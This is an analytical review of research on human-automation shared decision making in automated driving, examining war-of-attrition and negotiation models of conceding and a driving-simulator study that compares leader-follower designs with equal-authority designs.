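The 62 decisions are those in which a participant made at least two concessions. The 24 participants made 24 decisions each, so these are about 11 percent of the total, and eight participants made none of the 62.

A cost function with two adjustable numbers can match almost any pair of concession times. Suppose a participant has the values 7, 5, 3 and 1, faces a partner who doesn't move, and believes that the partner's stakes are uniformly distributed between 0 and 6. The concession-time formulas then require the disagreement cost to be 0.43 at the first concession and 1.21 at the second. The function can fit concessions at 6 and 10 seconds perfectly with $\theta_2 = 2.0$, and concessions at 2 and 11 seconds perfectly with $\theta_2 = 0.6$. In one of the published fits, the error is less than a ten-thousandth of a millisecond, which reflects the flexibility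 of the curve more than any insight into the participant. Testing the model would require a third concession, which would provide only one test.

The negotiation model did equally well on average with half as many parameters. It was also at a slight disadvantage, because the fitting procedure chose its concession rate to match the values of the offers but chose the war of attrition's cost function to match their times. The simpler model is therefore preferable on these data, although its errors varied more, with a maximum of 7.3 seconds compared with 4.8 for the war of attrition.

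Three seconds is also a generous margin for a decision that lasts 12. The margin comes from drivers who had to respond to a hazard, whereas these participants watched a bar run down and chose when to click. A more demanding test would have compared both models with a simple rule, such as predicting that each person concedes at their own average time.

### One cost function for many decisions

In theory, the disagreement cost is the same in every dispute and both sides know it. Rothfuß and colleagues tested this by making one cost function serve more and more decisions, using the five types in which both sides could concede:

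| One cost function for | Average of the largest errors | Worst error |
|---|---|---|
| Each person and type of decision | 0.67 s | 6.7 s |
| Each person | 3.6 s | 9.3 s |
| Everyone | 4.4 s | 9.0 s |

Rothfuß takes this as a reason to build automation that adapts to individuals, but the results point more strongly to a problem with the model itself. Giving each person their own cost function was not significantly better than using one for everybody. The error had already risen sharply when one function had to cover several types of decision by the same person. That suggests the model relates stakes to time incorrectly, which adapting to individuals would not fix.

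The war of attrition predicts that, whatever the cost function, people will wait longer before their first concession when the gap between their first and second choices is larger. Three of the types of decision differed only in the participant's own values, with gaps of 1, 2 and 4 points. With a cost of $t^2/24$ and the uniform belief from 0 to 6, the first concession should come after 1.5, 3.2 and 7.9 seconds. Yet Rothfuß saw no clear relation between the type of decision and when people made their offers.

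At least five participants always held back their second choice until the last second. This was sensible, because the points did not shrink with time and the program's schedule did not depend on what the participant did. In the example above, someone who waited past eight seconds and then clicked once earned 5 points, the most that the program ever allowed. Someone who conceded twice before eight seconds had passed earned 3. The fitted formula included a disagreement cost, but the game had only a deadline. The study is therefore reasonable evidence that people concede late when a deadline is the only pressure on them, but much weaker evidence of how they behave when delay itself is penalized.

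In a second round, participants could signal how much an option mattered to them by clicking it two or three times, which reduced its value by one or two points. Six people did this often, twelve occasionally and six never. Rothfuß suggests that designers should make the benefit of signalling more obvious, but signalling had hardly any benefit in this experiment because the program did not respond to it.

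### Contests with people on both sides

Economists have run a better test of the two-option model. In *War of Attrition*, Oprea, Wilson and Zillante (2010) had 190 people play 3,800 contests as firms in a market too small for two. While both firms stayed, each usually lost money every second. Once one left, the other usually made a profit until the round ended. Each player knew their own running costs and the range from which the computer drew the other player's. A firm with low costs loses less by waiting and gains more by winning, so it corresponds to the side with the larger stake.

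In the second half of each session, the higher-cost firm left first in 76 percent of rounds and the lower-cost firm in 18 percent. The remaining rounds ended before either firm left. When the costs were far apart, the higher-cost firm almost always left first. Oprea and colleagues calculated exit times from the theory, without fitting anything to the players, and the median difference between actual and predicted times was zero.

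A few firms in the experiment had costs low enough to profit even while sharing, so they should never give in. The presence of such firms removes the lopsided equilibria if both sides hold the same beliefs. They made up about 2 percent of firms in half the sessions and about 14 percent in the other half. Players gave up sooner in the sessions with more of them, as the theory predicts.

Other experiments fit less well. Hörisch and Kirchkamp (2008), in *Less fighting than expected*, found that people in wars of attrition systematically give up too early. Oprea and colleagues cite a three-player contest by Bilodeau and others in which every player knew everyone's payoffs. The player who should have given way did so only 41 percent of the time.

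These results make it plausible that the side with more at stake usually outlasts the other when there are two options, delay costs real money and both sides have had practice. The results don't cover more than two options or a machine opponent. If drivers resemble Hörisch and Kirchkamp's participants, an automation that follows the formula will win more often than its stakes justify.

### Stakes and a first belief

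To build an automation from the n-stage war of attrition, designers first need to score each option. These scores also set the automation's stakes. Rothfuß recommends no more than four options, about as many as a person can attend to at once. The driver may judge the options differently from the automation, but their criteria should overlap. If the automation scores options only by travel time and the driver judges them only by scenery, neither can infer much from the other's reluctance to give way.

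The automation also needs an initial belief about the human's stakes. Rothfuß offers two options. The first copies the distribution of the automation's own stakes, which assumes that the driver values the roads much as the automation does. That assumption is doubtful in the disputes that matter most, where each side has information the other lacks. The second is a uniform distribution over a suitable range, such as the range of the automation's own stakes.

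A uniform belief breaks the model's own conditions. The model requires the density to be zero at a stake of zero and positive at every larger stake, fading away only as stakes grow without limit. A uniform density is positive at zero and stops abruptly at some upper limit $b$. The first breach does no harm to the concession times, since the formula multiplies the density by the stake, and a side with nothing at stake still concedes at once. The upper limit does matter. With two options, the formula becomes

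$$c(t(s)) = \int_0^s \frac{x}{b-x}\,dx = b\,\ln\frac{b}{b-s} - s$$

which grows without limit as the stake $s$ approaches $b$. A side with a stake of $b$ therefore never concedes, because it believes that the other side's stake can't be higher.

More options bring the limit closer, because each concession by the automation raises the lowest stake that it thinks the human could have. Take an automation with values of 7, 5, 3 and 1, a disagreement cost of $t^2/24$ and a human who doesn't move:

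| Upper limit of the belief | First concession | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | never | never | never |
| 6 | 3.2 s | 5.4 s | never |
| 6.1 | 3.2 s | 5.3 s | 11.6 s |
| 8 | 2.7 s | 4.2 s | 6.0 s |

The first row follows the suggestion literally, since every stake on this automation's list is 2, and the resulting automation never gives way. Rothfuß warns designers to check that the formula still yields definite concession times. A safe rule is to set the limit well above the difference between the automation's best and worst options, 6 in this case. A Rayleigh belief, which has no upper limit, avoids the problem.

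### Learning stakes from concession times

The first belief is only a guess, so the automation should improve it by watching the human. Rothfuß and colleagues call this the inverse game in their work on the n-stage war of attrition. Each stake gives a different concession time, so the automation can infer the stake from the time it observes.

What it learns depends on who conceded. If the human did, the automation works out the human's stake, $\hat s$, and adds it to the belief:

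$$f_{m+1}(x) = \frac{m}{m+1}\,f_m(x) + \frac{1}{m+1}\,\delta(x-\hat s)$$

Here $f_m$ is the belief in stage $m$, and $\delta$ is a spike that puts all its probability on a single value. If the automation conceded, it knows only that the human would have held out longer. It calculates the stake $\hat s$ at which the human would have conceded at that same moment, then shifts some probability to the stakes above it:

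$$f_{m+1}(x) = \frac{m}{m+1}\,f_m(x) + \frac{1}{m+1}\cdot\frac{f_m(x)\,\mathbf{1}[x>\hat s]}{1-F_m(\hat s)}$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}[x>\hat s]$ is 1 for stakes above $\hat s$ and 0 for the rest, and $F_m$ is the cumulative distribution.

In the earlier Rayleigh example, a side with stake $s$ concedes after $s^{1.5}$ seconds. If the human concedes first after 5.2 seconds, the automation infers a stake of 3. Its new belief gives half its weight to a stake of 3 and half to the old belief. If the automation concedes first after 2.8 seconds, it infers that the human's stake is above 2 and raises the probability of such a stake from 61 to 80 percent. The initial belief has the weight of a single observation, so after nine observed concessions by the human it makes up a tenth of the total.

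The spikes make the automation erratic at first. With half the probability on a stake of exactly 3, an automation concedes after 3.0 seconds if its own stake is slightly below 3, and after 7.7 seconds if it is slightly above. Before the update, it would have conceded after about 5.2 seconds in either case. Spreading each observation over a range of nearby stakes would make these jumps smaller. An update during a dispute can also produce a concession time that has already passed. Rothfuß suggests that the automation should either concede immediately when this happens or postpone all updates until the dispute is over.

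A harder problem is that the inverse game works only if the human follows the war-of-attrition formula. If a driver always waits until 11.5 seconds into a 12-second decision to concede, as some participants did, the automation will infer a stake of 5.1 every time, whether the driver stands to save six minutes or has only a slight preference. After one such concession, the driver's slowness alone leads an automation with a stake of 3 to give way after 3.0 seconds instead of 5.2.

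If the automation also had data on what the driver could see, such as a lorry blocking the left-hand road, it would have some independent evidence of the stake.

### Choosing the cost of disagreement

Rothfuß suggests $t^2$ as the shape of the cost function because the fitted exponents averaged 1.95. But they ranged from almost 0 to 14.5, and the four fits he plots as examples have exponents of 0.4, 3.3, 5.3 and 6.3. Halfway through the decision, the disagreement cost has reached 76 percent of its final value with an exponent of 0.4, but less than 3 percent with an exponent of 5.3. A squared cost is a convenient starting point, but the study doesn't show that it describes a typical person. The fitted exponents also depend on the uniform belief that Rothfuß and colleagues assigned to their participants.

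He advises scaling the disagreement cost so that, at the deadline, it roughly equals the difference in value between the automation's best and worst options. For values from 7 to 1 and a deadline of 12 seconds, the cost is $t^2/24$, as in the table above. He expects the resulting automation to be neither too compliant nor too dominant.

That depends just as much on the automation's belief. The average concession rate in the study was 0.2, and a person with that rate and the values 7, 5, 3 and 1 first concedes after 9.6 seconds. If the automation values the options in the opposite order and its belief has an upper limit of 8, it makes all three of its concessions by 6.0 seconds, and the person gets their first choice. With an upper limit of 6.1, the automation has made only two concessions by the time the person makes one, and they settle on the person's second choice.

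Resetting the scale for every decision has a worse effect. Suppose the automation's values are 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 because the four roads differ by only a few seconds. If designers shrink both the disagreement cost and the range of the belief to match, every concession comes at the same time as before. The automation then holds out as long over seconds as over minutes, so the length of its resistance no longer shows how much is at stake. Since that information is the main reason for having a contest, designers should use one scale for all decisions, based on the largest difference they expect to matter.

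For the negotiation model, Rothfuß proposes that the automation start with the average human concession rate of 0.2 and adapt from there. A drawback is that the automation also copies people's habit of settling at the last moment. If both sides use the 0.2 rate and rank the same four options in opposite order, they first concede after 9.6 seconds and agree only after 11.1.

### How long a dispute can last

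As a rough rule, Rothfuß allows three seconds per option, the reaction time he used to judge the fits, so four options take 12 seconds and two take six. Some participants said they had enough time to decide deliberately. But they were sitting at a computer and expecting a decision every few seconds, and a driver who has been reading would probably need longer.

Even the six seconds that two options require are too long for an emergency. A car travelling at 20 metres per second covers 120 metres in that time. In Na and Cole's example of a pedestrian who runs into the road, the driver and the controller planned only two seconds, or 40 metres, ahead. A two-second contest wouldn't work either, because participants often took up to two seconds just to make their first choice. A driver would have no time left to notice the automation's offer or hold out against it. In an emergency one side has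 to be in charge from the start, as the automation is in automatic emergency braking.

The rule also limits ordinary decisions. Eight seconds before a junction, the driver and the car have time for a dispute over two roads but not three. To include more roads, the car has to start the dispute earlier, when the driver may not yet be able to see what is on them.

### Who decides when time runs out

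The n-stage war of attrition doesn't guarantee agreement, so designers must decide whose choice takes effect at the deadline. Rothfuß holds that, for legal and ethical reasons, the human must make the final choice whenever the decision has serious consequences. If only comfort is at stake, he would also allow the automation to make it. Either way, the fallback is a leader-follower rule. He adds that the display should make clear when the dispute begins and ends and which choice takes effect.

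Like the coin toss in the two-option contest, this fallback changes behaviour before it applies. In the same Rayleigh example, the disagreement cost is $t^2/12$ and the two sides have eight seconds to decide. If the human has the final say, one who waits from time $t$ until the deadline loses a further $(64-t^2)/12$ points but is certain to win. If both sides have followed the formula for 5.3 seconds, the human's stake must be at least 3.0, and waiting for the deadline would lose another 3.0 points. From then on, a human who is still holding out does better to wait than to concede. The automation gains nothing by resisting further, so it should give way by then.

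If the human loses nothing by waiting, as in the concession study, the same reasoning applies from the first second, and the human is the leader. Equal authority remains only to the extent that waiting is unpleasant or harmful enough for a driver with little at stake to give way early. This is much less than equal authority, but it may be a reasonable compromise, since the automation can then win the disputes that the driver cares least about.

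The human's last word is also useless if the human hasn't chosen anything. Rothfuß recommends starting each dispute with the human's first choice. When the automation could start the dispute in the concession study, people often did nothing until shortly before the deadline and then only reacted. A sleeping driver won't make a first choice, so the dispute never begins and the fallback has no human decision to carry out. The car still needs a default, such as following its own route or stopping safely, which makes the automation the leader for that driver.

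## Four designs compared in a driving simulator

Rothfuß tested his two equal-authority models in a driving simulator against the two leader-follower models with a fixed leader. Each participant drove with all four designs, so the two types of model can be compared directly.

### The street grid and what each side knew

The 33 participants sat in front of three screens, with a touchscreen on their right. The simulated car steered itself, and the steering wheel and pedals did nothing. Participants had to settle on a direction with the automation at each junction and reach a marked destination as quickly as possible.

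The streets formed a grid of 12 by 8 junctions, with the start and the destination at opposite corners. At most junctions the car could go left, straight on or right. An empty street took 14.5 seconds to drive. Traffic added a delay that depended on the vehicle: 3.6 seconds for a car, 7.3 for a van, 14.5 for a bus and 29 for a truck. Rothfuß counts delays in steps of 3.6 seconds, so a truck adds eight steps. The quickest route took about six minutes, passing through 17 junctions with 29 steps of delay.

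Participants could see a map and the traffic on the streets leading out of the next junction. The automation had delay data for the whole grid, but at some junctions Rothfuß gave it false data for the nearest streets to simulate sensors that lagged behind changes in traffic.

He built three kinds of junction. At a conflict junction, the two sides differed on both their first and second choices, and each side's first choice was at least three steps better than its second, based on what that side knew. At a persuasion junction, one side had a preference this strong while the other saw a difference of only one step. At a trivial junction, both sides ranked the same direction first, so participants learned that not every junction brought a dispute.

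| Kind of junction | Automation misreads nearby traffic | In the grid | On the quickest route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict | No | 15 | 2 |
| Conflict | Yes | 14 | 4 |
| Persuasion, automation has the strong preference | No | 16 | 4 |
| Persuasion, automation has the strong preference | Yes | 7 | 2 |
| Persuasion, driver has the strong preference | No | 10 | 2 |
| Trivial | No | 30 | 3 |

The automation misread the traffic at 21 of these 92 junctions, but at 6 of the 17 on the quickest route.

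### The interface and the four drives

Approaching each junction, participants had a three-second countdown to look at the traffic, then nine seconds to settle on a direction. The participant chose first, on the touchscreen. The automation's first choice then appeared immediately on a head-up display, and both could add more directions until they had one in common. After each junction, the screen showed how many steps the choice had added compared with the best one available, and the total so far.

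The designs differed in what the automation did when the two sides disagreed:

| Design | What the automation does | Whose choice takes effect without agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Human leads | Can show its own choice, but accepts the participant's without resistance | Participant's |
| Automation leads | Keeps to its own choice | Automation's |
| Adaptive negotiation | Gives way as its target falls towards the deadline | Participant's |
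| n-stage war of attrition | Gives way when it reaches its concession time | Automation's |

The participants were 27 men and 6 women with an average age of 29. All had driving licences, and about a third had used a driving simulator before. They practised on a smaller grid with a random mixture of designs, then drove once with each design, in an order that varied from person to person. Rothfuß used the same grid every time but rotated the map so that nobody would recognise it, and he didn't tell participants which design they were using.

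### One junction under each design

The following example of a conflict junction fits Rothfuß's rules, though the figures are invented. The street to the left is empty, but the automation wrongly detects a truck there.

| Delay in steps | Left | Straight on | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next street (the driver sees this) | 0 | 4 | 8 |
| Roads beyond (the automation knows this) | 3 | 4 | 8 |
| True total | 3 | 8 | 16 |
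| Total as the automation calculates it | 11 | 8 | 16 |

When the driver leads, they turn left, which is the best choice. If the automation leads instead, it goes straight and loses five steps, or 18 seconds.

The two equal-authority designs first convert the automation's totals into scores. If $t(d)$ is the total for direction $d$, and $t_{\max}$ and $t_{\min}$ are the largest and smallest totals at that junction, the score is

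$$v(d) = \frac{t_{\max} - t(d)}{t_{\max} - t_{\min}}$$

Going straight scores 1, turning left scores 5/8 = 0.625 and turning right scores 0, so the automation's stake is 1 − 0.625 = 0.375. In the negotiation design, the automation starts with a concession rate of 0.3, so its target falls to 0.625 after 9 × 0.375^0.3 = 6.7 seconds, and it then offers the left turn.

For the war of attrition, Rothfuß used a squared disagreement cost and an initial belief spread evenly over the range of the automation's own stakes. If that range runs from 0 to 1, a side with stake $s$ first concedes after

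$$t(s) = 9\sqrt{-\ln(1-s) - s} \text{ seconds}$$

For a stake of 0.375, this is 2.8 seconds. A driver who scores the streets by the visible traffic has a stake of 0.5 and would hold out for 7.8 seconds at the average human concession rate of 0.2. The automation gives way first in both designs, and the car turns left.

Now suppose that the automation has read the left-hand street correctly, but a truck is blocking a road further on. Its total for the left is again 11, and this time the figure is right, so the best choice is to go straight on. The driver sees the same traffic as before, and the automation calculates the same scores. Every design therefore makes the same choice as before:

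| Design | Direction | Loss if the truck is a misreading | Loss if the truck is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human leads | Left | 0 | 3 steps |
| Automation leads | Straight on | 5 steps | 0 |
| Adaptive negotiation | Left, after 6.7 s | 0 | 3 steps |
| War of attrition | Left, after 2.8 s | 0 | 3 steps |

Neither equal-authority design can distinguish a misreading from a real delay, because a misreading and a real delay give the automation the same stake. At this junction, both designs reproduce the human leader's decisions, including the bad one. They can do better than both leaders over a whole drive only if, at some junctions, the side that is wrong also has less at stake.

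The quickest route through the grid included four persuasion junctions, where the automation was right and had a strong preference, while the driver saw almost no difference between two directions. A driver in the lead who stuck to their first choice would lose at least three steps at each of them. Under bargaining, the driver would have little reason to hold out, so the car would probably take the better street.

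Other junctions put bargaining at a disadvantage. At two junctions on the quickest route, the automation had a strong preference based on a misreading, and the driver saw too little difference between the directions to resist it. At two others, the driver strongly preferred one direction, but the automation had correct figures and ranked a different direction slightly ahead. Giving way to the driver there would lose at least one step.

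The conflict junctions allowed no compromise. Each offered three directions, and the one that neither side ranked first could be a compromise only if both ranked it second. Rothfuß made their second choices differ, so any agreement gave one side its first choice. The contest therefore in effect decided who would lead at that junction.

Some evidence from pairs of people suggests that flexible leadership of this kind can work well. Asia Research News' *The importance of a leader–follower relationship for performing tasks* describes a transport task in which pairs did better than individuals when the two partners faced different physical conditions. In these pairs, the partners worked out for themselves who would lead. Pairs facing the same conditions developed no such roles and took longer than individuals.

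A drawback of Rothfuß's scoring is that it resets the scale for every decision, with the best direction always scoring 1 and the worst 0. A one-step preference therefore gives the automation a stake of 0.125 if its worst direction is eight steps behind its best, but 0.5 if the worst is two steps behind. In the war of attrition, the automation would give way after 0.8 seconds in the first case and 4.0 seconds in the second, although its preference is worth 3.6 seconds of travel time in both.

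### Travel times and ratings

Participants reached the destination faster with the two equal-authority designs. Rothfuß measured how many steps each drive took beyond the quickest route and plotted the results for each design, but did not list averages. After each drive, participants used five-point scales to rate how satisfying the cooperation was, how intuitive the interaction was, and how reliable and how transparent the automation's behaviour was. Rothfuß treats the reliability rating as a measure of trust.

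He compared the designs with the Kruskal-Wallis test, which ranks all the results together and gives a number, $H$, that is larger when the groups' average ranks are further apart. At the usual 5 percent level, a difference is significant if $H$ is above 3.84 for two groups or 7.82 for four.

| Measure | H, both leaders against both equal-authority designs | H, four designs separately |
|---|---|---|
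| Extra travel time | 72.1 | 64.8 |
| Satisfaction | 83.8 | 84.8 |
| Trust | 52.5 | 52.7 |
| Intuitiveness | 24.2 | 24.9 |
| Transparency | 7.6 | 11.4 |

Every value is above its threshold. With 132 drives, an $H$ of 65 to 72 means a drive with an equal-authority design was faster than a drive with a fixed leader roughly nine times out of ten. But at least one of the two figures for travel time must be wrong, because merging four groups into two cannot raise $H$ on the same data. Both figures are so far above the threshold that a moderate error would not change the conclusion.

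The test also assumes that different people drove with each design, although everyone drove with all four. This assumption usually makes real differences harder to detect, so it is unlikely to have produced such large ones.

Rothfuß then compared the designs in pairs with t-tests. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the two designs were alike. Values of 0.000 are rounded to three decimal places.

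| Pair | Extra travel time | Satisfaction | Trust | Intuitiveness | Transparency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automation leads / negotiation | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.004 | 1 |
| Automation leads / war of attrition | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 1 |
| Human leads / negotiation | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.022 | 0.016 |
| Human leads / war of attrition | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.003 | 0.026 |
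| Automation leads / human leads | 0.042 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.304 |
| Negotiation / war of attrition | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

His first hypothesis was that the equal-authority designs would produce faster drives than the leader designs, and it held in all four comparisons. His second was that participants would find the equal-authority designs more satisfying, trustworthy and intuitive, but less transparent. Participants did find them more satisfying, trustworthy and intuitive than either leader design. However, they rated the equal-authority designs as less transparent only when compared with the design in which the human led, not the one in which the automation led.

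Two of Rothfuß's statements conflict with these tests. He writes that participants found human leadership more transparent than every other design, but the difference between human and automation leadership was not significant (p = 0.304). He also writes that travel times under the two leaders did not differ significantly, but the p-value of 0.042 is below his 5 percent threshold. The second error matters more because he uses this claim to argue that he had not handicapped the leading automation.

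The war of attrition and the negotiation model did not differ significantly on any of the five measures. Many of the p-values are exactly 1, which suggests that Rothfuß corrected for multiple comparisons. If he multiplied each p-value by six, the number of pairs, any original value above about 0.17 would appear as 1. A p-value of 1 therefore doesn't prove that the two designs were equivalent, and the tests could have missed a modest difference between them.

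In theory, the two designs should have responded quite differently to a stubborn driver, who can always win in the negotiation design but not in the war of attrition. Perhaps few disputes lasted until the deadline. Rothfuß recommends counting how often each side concedes in such experiments but doesn't report those counts for this one, so it is hard to know how much bargaining took place.

The claims in the later journal version are more cautious. In the thesis, Rothfuß presents the results as evidence that cooperation between equals outperforms both human and automated decision-making. In the abstract of *Human-Machine Cooperative Decision Making Outperforms Individualism and Autonomy*, Rothfus, Worner and colleagues (2023) write that the results "indicate an added value" and that designing machines as equal partners "may be beneficial". The abstract mentions performance, trust and satisfaction,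 but not intuitiveness or the loss of transparency.

### What the ratings measured

Participants called the equal-authority designs pleasant and praised their willingness to compromise. They found the leading automation "too dominant" and complained that the following automation took no responsibility. Rothfuß concludes that people prefer to cooperate with a machine as an equal.

Participants may also have liked the designs that gave them better scores, since the screen showed them after every junction how much time they had lost. Rothfuß reports an average correlation of −0.81 between extra travel time and satisfaction. This correlation would appear if the score determined the ratings, but also if participants liked being equal partners for its own sake, because the two equal-authority designs were also the faster ones. Separating the explanations would require hiding the score or testing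 a leader-follower design that was just as fast.

Participants also weren't told who was in charge and had to work it out from the automation's behaviour. This may have made the automation seem unresponsive when it led and indifferent when it followed. Much of the value of a fixed order comes from both sides knowing it. Drivers who know that the automation decides will not waste effort on proposals, and those who know that they have the final say can treat the automation's choice as advice. The experiment had to conceal the order so that participants wouldn't judge the designs by their labels, but drivers of a real car would learn from its manual who leads.

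### A task that rewards joint decisions

Rothfuß built a task in which neither side always made the better decision. He requires this of experiments on joint decisions, and without it there would be little cooperation to study. But it also meant that a fixed leader was bound to make mistakes that the other side could have prevented.

The size of the advantage must depend on how Rothfuß set the automation's errors. If the automation had never misread the nearby traffic, following it at every junction would have produced the quickest route. If its information had been much worse, human leadership would have been harder to beat. He tested only one setting, with misreadings at more than a third of the junctions on the quickest route. Repeating the experiment with fewer and more misreadings would show how good the automation has to become before letting it lead is the better arrangement.

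Research on other tasks gives reason to expect such a reversal. MIT Sloan's *Humans and AI* (2024) reports a meta-analysis in which combinations of people and AI often made worse decisions than the better of the two alone. On average, the combinations did better than either alone on tasks where people outperformed the AI. In one bird-identification task, people classified 81 percent of images correctly, the AI 73 percent, and the two together 90 percent. According to MIT Sloan, people who are better at a task are probably also better at knowing when to trust the AI. Participants in the simulator had little basis for judging when to trust the automation, because they saw the direction it chose but not the delays it had calculated.

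Holding out in the simulator also added nothing to the travel time, because the nine seconds ran while the car was on its way to the junction. The experiment's measure of performance therefore left out the main drawback of a war of attrition. The questionnaire asked how strenuous each drive had been, but Rothfuß doesn't report the answers. The same contest could have looked much worse if the car had had to slow down until the two sides agreed.

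### What the follower could tell the leader

The automation could communicate only by selecting directions. A human leader might see its first choice, but not why that direction was better or by how much. In the equal-authority designs, drivers could also learn from how long the automation kept its selection and which direction it selected next. The designs therefore differed both in who had authority and in how much information the driver got from the automation. The extra information may explain some of the equal-authority designs' advantage, and a designer could provide it while keeping the human as leader.

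At the junction in the worked example, a display of the delays on the roads beyond, like the one suggested for the earlier crossroads, would let a human leader choose correctly whether or not the truck was real. Each equal-authority design would still be wrong in one of the two cases. Adding three pairs of numbers in a few seconds is a fair amount to ask of the driver, but the computer could show the traffic in each direction as a coloured bar.

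Rothfuß left out systems that advise the driver because he thought the decisions were too clear for advice to help. This reason is hard to accept, since a driver who led could not see the delays beyond the next street. He also left out systems that shift authority during a drive, arguing that each decision was too short for the automation to recognise what the driver intended. The experiment therefore compared bargaining with only the simplest leader-follower designs.

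In the simulator, each side could give a confidence rating instead of holding out for several seconds. Yáñez, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*, weight each side's judgement by its confidence. The Max Planck Institute for Neurobiology of Behavior reports that people improved the results even on tasks where the machine was better, and that the method works with any teammates who can express confidence. Confidence ratings wouldn't have solved the problem at the junction in the worked example, though, because the automation calculates the same preference whether the truck is real or not.

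Giving a human leader better advice may also help less than calculated. The University of Cologne's *Collaboration and delegation between humans and artificial intelligence* describes an experiment in which people classified images and could pass some to an AI. They could have outperformed every other arrangement by delegating the right images, but they misjudged which ones were hard for them, even when they tried to delegate well. Drivers might similarly overrate what they can see from the junction. A display of delays would give them more definite information than their own sense of difficulty, but only an experiment that included the display could show whether they would use it.

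### Travel time and danger

Every dispute in the simulator was about travel time. A wrong turn could only make the drive longer, and both kinds of mistake were measured in the same unit. In a dispute about whether to brake for a possible pedestrian, stopping unnecessarily would lose a few seconds, but failing to stop could kill someone. A rule that compares stakes would need to weight these outcomes very differently, and a misreading by the automation's sensors would distort the comparison when someone's life could depend on it.

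Who makes the final choice would also matter more. Giving the automation the final choice in the war of attrition made little difference in the simulator. Soeffker and Shyshova (2025) question the usual practice of giving people the final decision on matters of life and death when the machine is more reliable. The driving experiment has little bearing on that question because Rothfuß set the automation's error rate himself and no participant could cause a crash.

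The study also didn't test an inattentive driver. Rothfuß involved drivers in these choices to keep them aware of the traffic, but he didn't measure whether they became more aware or could take over the steering. The participants had nothing else to do and faced a new decision several times a minute. A driver on a motorway might go half an hour without one, then have nine seconds to notice the display, look at the road and decide whether to hold out.
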